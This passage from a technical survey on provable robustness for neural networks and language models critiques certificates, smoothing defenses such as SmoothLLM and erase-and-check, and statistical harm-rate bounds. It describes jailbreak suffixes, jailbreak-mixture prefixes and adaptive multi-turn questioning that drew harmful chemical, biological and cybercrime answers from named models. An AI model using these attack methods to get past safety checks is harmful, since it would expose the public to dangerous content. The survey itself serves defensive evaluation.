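| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network, such as the one Bazinet and colleagues tested, is about 94% accurate. A network with a guarantee at 2/255 is therefore about ten percentage points less accurate, and one with a guarantee at 8/255 is 37 points less.

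The undecided cases show how much of the remaining shortfall is due to the verifier. At 8/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.5% and 36.8%, so the bound is tight and the low figure reflects the network itself. At 2/255, the ranges are 66.0–72.6% for the standard network and 60.3–74.6% for the wide one. The wide network could be more robust, but a buyer who needs a proof would have to choose the standard one.

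### Guardrail classifiers

Companies that deploy language models often add a *guardrail classifier*, a second model that detects harmful prompts or answers. Anyone proving something about such a classifier must first specify which inputs the proof covers. For a photograph, these can be all images whose pixel values stay within a fixed range of the original's, but no comparable range defines "harmful text".

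In May 2026, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues defined the region inside the network instead, in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. A guardrail classifier turns a prompt into a vector $x$ at its last layer, computes a score from $w^\top x + b$, and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic prompts from the public dataset ToxiGen through three classifiers they had built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then rotated the axes to fit the resulting vectors and drew the smallest box around them.

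Finding the worst point of the box takes one pass through the coordinates. If coordinate *i* ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the smallest possible value before the final squashing function is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. The calculation is exact, but it covers only the classifier's last step. The proof does not cover the transformer that turns the prompt into a vector, where nearly all the computation happens.

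The test failed for all three classifiers. It also failed when Kezins and colleagues grouped the prompts into clusters and drew a separate box around each. They describe the failures as safety holes and as proof that the classifiers give no strict guarantee.

For the single boxes, this result was certain in advance. Each box contains the vectors of all 10,000 prompts by construction, and the classifiers had already missed some of those prompts. The Llama classifier's lowest score for a toxic prompt was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. One such prompt is enough to make the box fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts reveals it. The verification also identifies a worst point in each box, but nobody can turn that point back into text, and there may be no text that produces it.

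The boxes do not match the set of harmful prompts well either. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic prompts and checked whether 100 others fell inside. For GPT-2, 83% of the new toxic prompts fell inside the single box, but so did at least 44% of 100 harmless ones. A classifier that passed the test would have to flag every harmless prompt inside the box. For Llama, only 23% of the new toxic prompts fell inside, so a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%.

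Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of the fitted probability lies above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. They call these figures probabilistic certificates, but the figures describe the fitted distributions, which may differ from real prompts. On 100 toxic test prompts, the same classifiers caught 85%, 100% and 86%, so the "certified" share was too high for GPT-2 and much too low for BERT.

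A held-out bound would have been better. The classifiers were trained on a different dataset, so almost none of the 10,000 toxic prompts had been used in training. Counting the misses would put the true miss rate on prompts of this kind within 1.2 percentage points of the observed rate, at 95% confidence. The bound would also apply to the whole classifier.

The competition uses a more sensible region for its sentence classifiers. Each box surrounds the vectors of one sentence and its automatically generated rewordings, and α,β-CROWN completed proofs for 418 of 1,080 such boxes. But a rewording that the generator missed can fall outside the box, and a failure inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

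### Proofs from an account of the mechanism

Branch and bound uses a network's weights without an explanation of how the network works. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithm a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an explanation of this kind to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its inputs, with far less computation than testing every input would take.

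The experiment used 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test them all. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

The models work in a simple way that depends little on the order of the numbers. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The model then copies whatever it attends to.

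A proof can use this structure to skip most inputs. Attention takes a weighted average, so mixing several wrong numbers does no more harm than repeating the most harmful one. If the model is right on a certain set of sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. Checking only the simpler sequences reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and still proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

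Shorter proofs also have to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, and this restriction reduces accuracy much more. The table gives the averages over all 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider only two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
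| The same, without correcting for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Consider two at a time, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |
| Consider two at a time, with a crude error limit on the direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The direct path is the part of the model that bypasses attention. Always answering "63" would be right 6.1% of the time, and all but the last of these bounds are higher than that. The simplified versions save little computation here, but the computation they need would grow more slowly with the size of the model.

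The fall from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from the same error as in interval bounds on two identical units. Suppose a score is the sum of $f(x,y) = y$ and $g(y,z) = -y$, with $y$ between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimizing the two parts separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because $f$ is smallest at $y = 0$ and $g$ at $y = 10$. The correction moves the part of $g$ that depends only on $y$ into $f$ before minimizing. Knowing where this will help requires understanding which parts of the model depend on which variables.

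Gross and colleagues found that better explanations give better bounds. One family of proofs treats the attention scores as depending only on the size of each number. The closer a model came to this description, the higher its proved accuracy for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a model's mechanism, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. This may be the best use of compact proofs, because it is hard to get a better guarantee of average accuracy than a random sample gives. With 8 errors in 10,000 random inputs, for example, we could be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 99.85%.

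The main obstacle to scaling these proofs is noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which is roughly a simple pattern plus small, apparently random deviations. These deviations mostly cancel in practice, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude too large. Approximating all four matrices by their simple patterns made the accuracy bound trivial even for a one-layer model. Bounds based on the product of Lipschitz constants fail on deep networks for a similar reason.

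Real language models also have components that these models lack, such as layer normalization and the large blocks of ReLU-like units between attention layers. Their vocabularies are larger too. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form about 127 trillion three-token combinations, so even the 95.3% proof would be infeasible without further shortcuts. A proof of this kind also needs an exact description of the inputs, which is easy to write for four random numbers but does not exist for human requests.

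Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise does not build up across layers. They suggest assuming that the noise is typical rather than worst-case. This might extend the method to larger models, but the result would be an estimate instead of a proof.

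## Randomized smoothing for images and prompts

Lipschitz bounds and verifiers work from a network's weights, which makes large networks hard for them to handle. Randomized smoothing does not use the weights. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. The guarantee holds for a classifier of any size or design, but it applies to that most common prediction, not to a single run of the original network.

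### From votes to a radius

Take any base classifier $f$ and a noise level $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier's answer at $x$ is the class that $f$ returns most often when independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts every input value. Suppose $f$ returns the top class with probability $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to $x$ shorter than

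$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, so it is 0 for 50% and about 1.28 for 90%. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, a simpler and slightly weaker radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof is based on the worst possible $f$. Changing the input by a vector $v$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $v$. The only known fact about $f$ is the share of the original cloud on which it returns the top class. The $f$ that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to $v$ and returns other classes only on the far side. That boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, and the top class's share falls to one half exactly when the shift reaches it. Because this $f$ is consistent with the votes, the votes alone are not enough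 to prove a larger radius.

The linear classifier with weights 1.2 and 1.6 has such a boundary. At (0, 1) its score is 0.6, and noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier therefore answers "yes" on $\Phi(1.2)$, or 88.5%, of the noisy inputs. The radius is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which equals the distance to the boundary.

For a real network, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the method estimates it:

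1. Run $f$ on a small batch of noisy copies, often 100, to find the most common class.
2. Run $f$ on a large fresh batch, often 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute the exact binomial lower limit on $p_A$, usually with a failure probability δ of 0.001.
4. If the limit is above ½, report the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{limit})$. Otherwise, give no answer.

Sampling caps the radius the method can certify. If all $n$ votes agree, the lower limit is $\delta^{1/n}$. For 100,000 votes and δ = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8, so the cap is about 3.8σ. A million votes would raise it only to about 4.4σ, and certifying 6σ would take about seven billion. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize.

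The formula with a separate $p_B$ can help when there are many classes. If the top class gets 40% of the votes and no other gets more than 10%, it gives a radius of 0.51σ, while the simpler formula gives none. But using a separate $p_B$ requires limits that hold for all classes at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing δ between the winner and the runner-up is not enough, because the votes also determine which class is the runner-up. It reports that two earlier papers divided δ incorrectly. Dividing δ among all 1,000 ImageNet classes is valid but makes the limits looser, so the paper first sorts the classes into a few groups.

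### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. The theorem holds for any $f$, so later researchers put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treated the pair as $f$. Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, as the denoiser. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the denoiser sometimes changes the picture. They searched for the noise whose denoised image most misled the classifier, and trained the classifier on those images.

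The table gives certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii, with accuracy on unaltered images in parentheses. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the last three methods themselves.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62% (73%) | 54% (73%) | 13% (59%) |
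| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 68% (76%) | 59% (76%) | 22% (67%) |
| Fine-tuning on the most misleading noise (2025) | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

At a radius of 1, the best Lipschitz network, LipNeXt, reached only 22.4%. However, Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval for their 74% runs from about 64% to 82%. Their lead of six images over the previous method is weak evidence of an improvement.

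Accuracy falls quickly as the noise increases. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) started from a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ImageNet. Across several denoising methods, the best smoothed version was 70% accurate at σ = 1 and 48% at σ = 2.

Different images tolerate different amounts of noise, so a single noise level suits few of them well. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second network to set the level for each image. The theorem requires the same noise level for the original and the changed image, so they must also certify that a small change to the image doesn't change the level. They therefore smooth the second network as well, report the smaller of the two certified radii and add the two failure probabilities. They report relative gains in ImageNet accuracy of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius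 1, with about 60% more computation.

### Faster certificates

In tests by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 runs of the network took about two minutes. Their method, described in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, takes 11 seconds. It approximates the network near the input by a linear function and calculates how noise would spread the class scores. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and draws the 100,000 votes from that distribution instead of running the network for each one.

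The result is only an approximation, although Lin and colleagues call it a formal guarantee. The binomial limit accounts for chance in the draws from the fitted distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The method never subtracts this difference from the limit. Their theorem about part of the difference assumes that the scores vary only slightly and leaves a constant unspecified.

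In their own experiments, they used a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and set σ to 0.5. According to their method, the correct class wins more than half the votes on 85.4% of test images. Real sampling confirmed this for only 8.4%, so the claimed lower limit must be false for roughly 77% of the images. At a radius of 1, their method certified 75.2% of images and real sampling certified none.

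A certificate can be both fast and sound. Voráček's 2024 method keeps the real votes but uses confidence limits that remain valid whenever the sampling stops. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, with almost the same certified accuracy. (This is one of the two papers in which Delattre and colleagues found δ divided incorrectly, but the simpler radius formula needs only one limit and avoids the problem.)

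### What an image radius covers

On a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by 1/388 of the full range, or about two thirds of one gray level out of 255. An ordinary image file cannot store this change, because the smallest step is one level, and moving every value by one level has a length of 1.5. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1 could also alter one value by 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

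A person would hardly notice these changes. Turning a 10-by-10 patch of pixels from black to white is a change of length 17, far larger than any radius in the table.

Many applications require limiting the change to each value instead of the total length of the change. A Euclidean radius of $R$ guarantees only $R/\sqrt d$ per value for an input with $d$ values. A 224-by-224 image needs a Euclidean radius of 12.2 to cover changes of up to 8/255 to every value, a common target. With 100,000 votes, certifying that radius requires σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values and needs a radius of 1.7.

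Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied distances of the form

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

which is Euclidean length for $p = 2$ and approaches the largest single change as $p$ grows. For a broad class of noise distributions that treat every value independently, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{\,1/2-1/p}$ when $p$ is above 2. In the limit of large $p$ this is $1/\sqrt d$, the same rate that normal noise already achieves.

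For Euclidean length, the exponent is zero. A limit by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, although it contains a factor of $5/\sqrt d$ and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) presents it as a curse of dimensionality. The formula multiplies that factor by roughly the typical length of the noise, which is $\sigma\sqrt d$ for normal noise, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension.

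Inputs can tolerate less noise in higher dimensions. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) considers a class that occupies a ball. For a ball of radius 1 in 30 dimensions, the certified radius at the center drops to zero at σ = 0.184, because half of the noisy copies then land outside the ball, although the true distance to the boundary is still 1. In 150,528 dimensions, σ would have to stay below about 1/388 for the certified radius to stay above zero, and the sampling cap would limit that radius to about 0.01.

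Photographs are an easier case because neighboring pixels are similar. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable under more noise. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's width and height allows about twice the σ and twice the radius. Because $\sqrt d$ also doubles, the change per value that the guarantee covers stays about the same.

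### Certificates for edited prompts

The smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character or token, so text has no equivalent of two thirds of a gray level. The usual measure is *edit distance*, the number of such changes needed to turn one text into another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a certificate by Huang and colleagues that compares bounds on the votes for the top class and the runner-up, much as the Euclidean certificate does. In safety applications, the vote is usually on whether to refuse a prompt. A certificate for a harmful prompt that the system refuses guarantees that the system will also refuse every version of it within a certain number of edits.

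Erase-and-check, which a team led by Kumar proposed in 2023, needs no random noise. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version with up to $d$ tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If someone adds up to $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the erased versions is the original, so the method is guaranteed to reject the altered prompt as long as the filter flags the original. The guarantee does not cover replaced tokens.

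The designer can choose $d$, but a larger $d$ takes more filter runs. Covering 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 runs. If the added tokens can be anywhere, covering three in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 runs. Each run also adds a chance of a false alarm. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that erase-and-check lowered a model's accuracy on harmless tasks from 96.5% to 88.5%.

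### SmoothLLM and its instability assumption

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes SmoothLLM, a defense that makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The defense runs the language model on every copy, takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

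Its certificate concerns text that someone has added to a harmful request to make the model comply. It assumes that the added text is *k-unstable*, which means that it stops working whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. Since the defender controls the random changes, the chance that a copy changes at least $k$ of those characters is easy to calculate. If that chance is $a$, the defense succeeds with probability at least

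$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$$

for $N$ copies. The certificate has no radius, because $k$ counts the defender's changes and not the attacker's. The added text can say anything, provided it is $k$-unstable, but nobody can check this for text that does not exist yet.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter language models. The added text became less effective as they changed more characters, but its success rate did not fall to zero, and one fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that the added text still works in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of copies with $k$ or more changed characters.

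In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, including the 100 of the added text, and the defense changes 24 characters per copy. With $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each copy has at least about a 93% chance of blocking the attack. Ten copies would then fail far less often than once in a thousand attempts, easily meeting the example's target of a 95% success rate.

That calculation requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for each added text separately, but the experiments measured an average over many. An average of 5% could also mean that 5% of the texts survive nearly any change. SmoothLLM would fail against those texts however many copies it made, even though its overall success rate would be close to 95%. The measurements also cover only known attacks that had not been adapted to the defense. The revised certificate is best read as a forecast of how SmoothLLM would do against similar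 attacks.

SmoothLLM also worsens answers for ordinary users, because the random changes garble their prompts too. Cheng and colleagues measured 74.3% accuracy on harmless tasks, down from 96.5%, although they were comparing SmoothLLM with a competing method of their own.

### Hiding tokens

That competing method hides a random selection of tokens in each copy and takes a vote on whether to refuse. Suppose a prompt has $N$ tokens, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and someone has replaced $r$ tokens. A copy contains none of the replacements with probability

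$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Such a copy is identical to one made from the original prompt, so the model's answer cannot differ. In the worst case, the answers on all the other copies change, so the top answer loses a share $1-\rho$ of the votes and the other answer gains it. The result is therefore safe only if the original margin exceeds $2(1-\rho)$. The proof by Cheng and colleagues reaches this condition, but their theorem and algorithm require only a margin above $1-2\rho$, which is much easier to meet.

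The mistake undermines the paper's main result, a median certified radius of 8 replacements at the recommended setting of keeping 70% of the tokens. At that setting, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies and could change all of their votes, so the method cannot certify even one replacement.

The table compares the reported radii with the largest the proof allows, even with a unanimous vote. It also shows the accuracy of the model, Llama-3-8B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

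| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

Covering one replacement therefore lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and covering six halves it. The certificate also assumes that nobody can alter the system's own instructions and that hidden tokens have no effect on the answer. It covers only replacements because the proof compares prompts position by position, and inserting a token shifts all the later ones.

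### Conversations

A conversation gives an attacker several attempts, and each can build on the model's earlier answers. If a model stays safe with probability at least $p$ in every turn, whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $p^k$. For $p = 0.95$, this bound falls to about 60% after ten turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tried to improve on it by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the risk within and between the groups.

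The test allowed five character edits per turn and covered six older models. The method's lower bounds on the chance of staying safe for five turns ranged from 28% for Vicuna-7B to 55% for GPT-4o, compared with 22% and 44% from simple multiplication. After ten turns, the method's bounds were 8% and 32%. The method doesn't change the model, so the model stays as useful, but a 55% chance of staying safe would not justify releasing a model.

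Even these figures are estimates rather than proved bounds. The theorems require the worst case over every permitted edit, which Liu and colleagues estimated from 100 samples per group. There are more than $10^{17}$ ways to replace five characters in a 100-character message, so the sample could easily miss the worst one.

Part of the claimed improvement is also impossible. Liu and colleagues define $\beta$ as a lower bound on the probability that a turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves most of its distance from unsafe states. They argue that $\beta^k$ improves on $p^k$ when $\beta$ is larger than $p$. But meeting both conditions can't be more likely than meeting the first alone, so $\beta$ cannot exceed the worst-case $p$. For LLaMA-2 they estimated $\beta$ at 0.79 and $p$ at 0.78, a difference that can only be due to estimation error.

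### Freely rewritten prompts

Rewording a request can change nearly every token. "How do I restart my router?" and "My internet box has frozen, what should I press?" ask for much the same help but share almost no words. A guarantee that covers six replacements, or twenty added tokens, does not apply to such a rewrite. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they tested conversations that moved gradually toward a harmful request, the models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, although the bounds do not cover those conversations.

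Larger radii would create a different problem, because a few edits to a prompt can change the right answer. Replacing one word turns "How do I kill a process?", a routine computing question, into "How do I kill a person?" A system certified to refuse the second prompt and every prompt within one edit of it must also refuse the first. Image certificates avoid this problem because a change of two thirds of a gray level never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

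Edit certificates are useful against someone who adds or alters a few tokens in a prompt that the system refuses. A certificate against rewording would need a distance based on meaning. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between numerical representations of sentences, but they have no certificate for a single turn under that measure. A random sample of real prompts includes rewordings, but it can bound only a model's average failure rate on them.

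## Statistical bounds on how often a language model does harm

To bound a model's average rate of harm, an evaluator needs only a way to draw prompts at random and a rule for judging the answers. The method does not require a measure of distance between prompts, so it can cover free rewording, whole conversations or images.

### From a distribution to an interval

The recipe has four steps:

1. Specify a distribution $D$ over prompts or conversations.
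2. Draw $n$ of them independently and run the model $M$ on each.
3. Apply a judge $J$, which marks each output as harmful (1) or harmless (0).
4. Count the harmful outputs and compute the Clopper–Pearson interval for

$$p = \Pr_{x\sim D,\; y\sim M(x)}\big[J(x,y)=1\big].$$

This is a held-out bound, so the number of parameters doesn't affect the interval. The evaluator doesn't need the weights, so the method also works on a model available only through a company's interface.

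The rate $p$ averages over both the choice of prompt and the randomness of the answer, so one answer per sampled prompt is enough to estimate it. A thousand answers to the same prompt would give a precise estimate of the rate for that prompt but almost no information about the rest of the distribution.

### Bias under jailbreak prefixes

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race. For gender, they asked a model to complete 250 sentences about professions. For race, they checked whether the model agreed with 48 stereotypes more readily for one group. Each trial added a random prefix to both prompts in a pair, and a detector compared the two answers.

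The most revealing prefixes were mixtures of jailbreaks, which are texts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The program took one well-known jailbreak, inserted instructions from others at random and replaced a few tokens. Each sentence or stereotype had its own certificate, computed from 50 trials at 95% confidence. The table shows the average limits on the probability of an unbiased pair of answers.

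| Model | Gender, measured without a prefix | Gender, jailbreak mixtures | Race, jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.9% | 90–99% | 92–100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.7% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 92–100% | 92–100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.8% | 91–100% | 93–100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 22–42% | 85–99% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 60–83% | 73–93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44–67% | 66–88% |
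| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80–96% | 93–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92–100% | 93–100% |

An ordinary benchmark would have rated all nine models as nearly free of gender bias. The unmodified jailbreak would not have exposed GPT-4 either, since 99.9% of its answers with that prefix were unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size. (Refusals count as unbiased, which accounts for some of the high scores.)

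Fifty trials without a biased answer give a lower limit of 92.9% on the rate of unbiased answers, so "93–100%" is the best result any model could have achieved. These certificates are enough to reject Mistral-7B for a job that requires 90% unbiased answers, but not to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is biased less than 7% of the time.

The 250 gender certificates for one model use 12,500 trials in total. If the trials are independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average rate over all 250 sentences within 1.2 percentage points of the observed average. By comparison, the average lower and upper limits from the separate certificates for Mistral-7B are 20 points apart. Separate certificates are useful for finding the worst sentences, but pooling the trials bounds the average much more tightly.

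### Harmful conversations

Attackers often spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, therefore sampled whole conversations. For each of 28 chemical or biological scenarios and 40 cybercrime scenarios, all with harmful goals, they had language models write 100 related but milder questions. They then linked questions with similar meanings to form a graph.

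One of their distributions picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Two others follow paths through the graph, so that each question leads naturally to the next. An adaptive version tends to move closer to the harmful goal when the model answers and further away when it refuses. The interval remains valid under adaptation because the attacker's whole procedure is part of the distribution and each conversation is still an independent draw.

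For each scenario and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations and counted a conversation as harmful if GPT-4o classified any answer in it as revealing the target information. The table gives the median 95% confidence limits across scenarios.

| Model | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, adaptive | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–14% | 0–7% | 0–7% |
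| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–11% | 20–47% | 3–21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10–34% | 32–61% | 9–31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15–40% | 39–68% | 37–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21–49% | 54–81% | 72–94% |
| Mistral Large | 45–74% | 57–83% | 65–89% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better or worse. Which attacks work best also depends on the model. Jailbreaks worked best against DeepSeek-R1, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly resisted them and was more vulnerable to adaptive questioning. A harm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution it was measured on.

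Testing questions one at a time would have missed much of this harm. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit exceeded the harm rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of scenario and distribution. It exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 22, so most of the difference comes from using a conversation instead of a single question.

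### Driving questions

Writing a new sampling program for each property can lead to mistakes, such as trials that are not independent. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small programming language for specifying the distributions to sample from. In some of its new examples, models that read images answer questions about scenes from a driving simulator, with 200 scenes per test.

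Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered that a right turn was possible in 78–88% of scenes in clear weather but only 3–10% of those in rain. The road was unobstructed in every scene, so the only possible mistake was to answer "no" when the car could have turned, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless describe the failures in rain as unsafe.

The braking test results are more worrying. Llava-1.5-7B had to say whether the car needed to stop. About half the scenes had a barrier in the road. The model was right in only 19–30% of clear scenes, worse than a coin flip. In one scene, it described the road as clear when a barrier was straight ahead. Both intervals are valid and narrow enough to base a decision on, but only the braking test bears directly on collisions.

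### Proving that a rate is too high

Suppose the acceptable harm rate is 1 in 10,000. A model that just meets this limit has a 1% chance of producing any harm in 100 trials, so one harmful answer in a planned test of 100 is enough to reject the model at 99% confidence. Showing that a model meets the limit takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful answers, even at 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule.

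A model that exceeds the limit less obviously can still be rejected with a fairly small test. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, a test of 3,000 prompts has an 80% chance of producing at least two failures. A model at the limit would produce that many less than 4% of the time.

Evaluators can find failures sooner by testing on a hostile distribution, and the harm rate there still implies a lower limit on the overall rate in ordinary use if some conversations follow that distribution. If one conversation in 1,000 follows a distribution with a harm rate of at least 50%, the overall rate is at least 1 in 2,000, however well the model behaves in the rest. However, a clean record against one kind of attack sets no upper limit on the harm from other attacks or from ordinary requests.

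### Searching the generation tree

Sampling is a poor way to find very rare answers, but a search can use the probability that a language model computes for each possible next token. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a search finds some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower limit on the total probability of harm. This limit has no sampling error and no δ. A search might need only a hundred runs of the model to reach a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in a million, while random sampling would need about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing it.

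Knowing where to search is difficult, so Nazeri and colleagues took the model's average internal activity on 64 harmful answers and subtracted its average on 64 harmless ones. The difference gives a direction, and their search favors probable branches whose activity points that way. A bad direction makes the search less efficient but can't make the lower limit false, because the limit counts only answers that the search has found.

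Each test allowed up to 1,000 generated tokens. For a request about bank robbery, Llama-3.2-3B produced no harmful answer in ordinary sampling, which put the rate between 0 and about 10%. The search raised the lower limit to 1.3 in a million. For Phi-4, the highest lower limit was about 3 in 100 trillion. These lower limits are non-vacuous, but they would change a decision only if the threshold were extremely strict. More searching can raise them but cannot show that a model is safe.

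In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute both upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer by also counting the probability of harmless answers. They expand the most probable unfinished answer first. Unfinished answers could still become harmful or harmless, so the gap between the bounds equals their total probability. The authors prove that no other order can resolve every unfinished answer above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

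Their tests covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. With up to 2,500 runs per prompt, they proved that for 281 of 300 prompts, Gemma-3-12B gives toxic continuations more than 10% of the time. With a comparison method based on sampling, they proved this for only 52.

That comparison method must also give a bound that is certain to hold, so it counts each distinct answer once, at its exact probability. An evaluator who accepts a tiny δ can learn far more from the same budget, which is enough to sample 78 complete answers of 32 tokens. If 70% of them are toxic, the probability of seeing at least that many when the true rate is 10% or less is below 1 in $10^{34}$. For prompts like this, the added certainty from BEAVER would not affect a decision.

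### From single prompts to many

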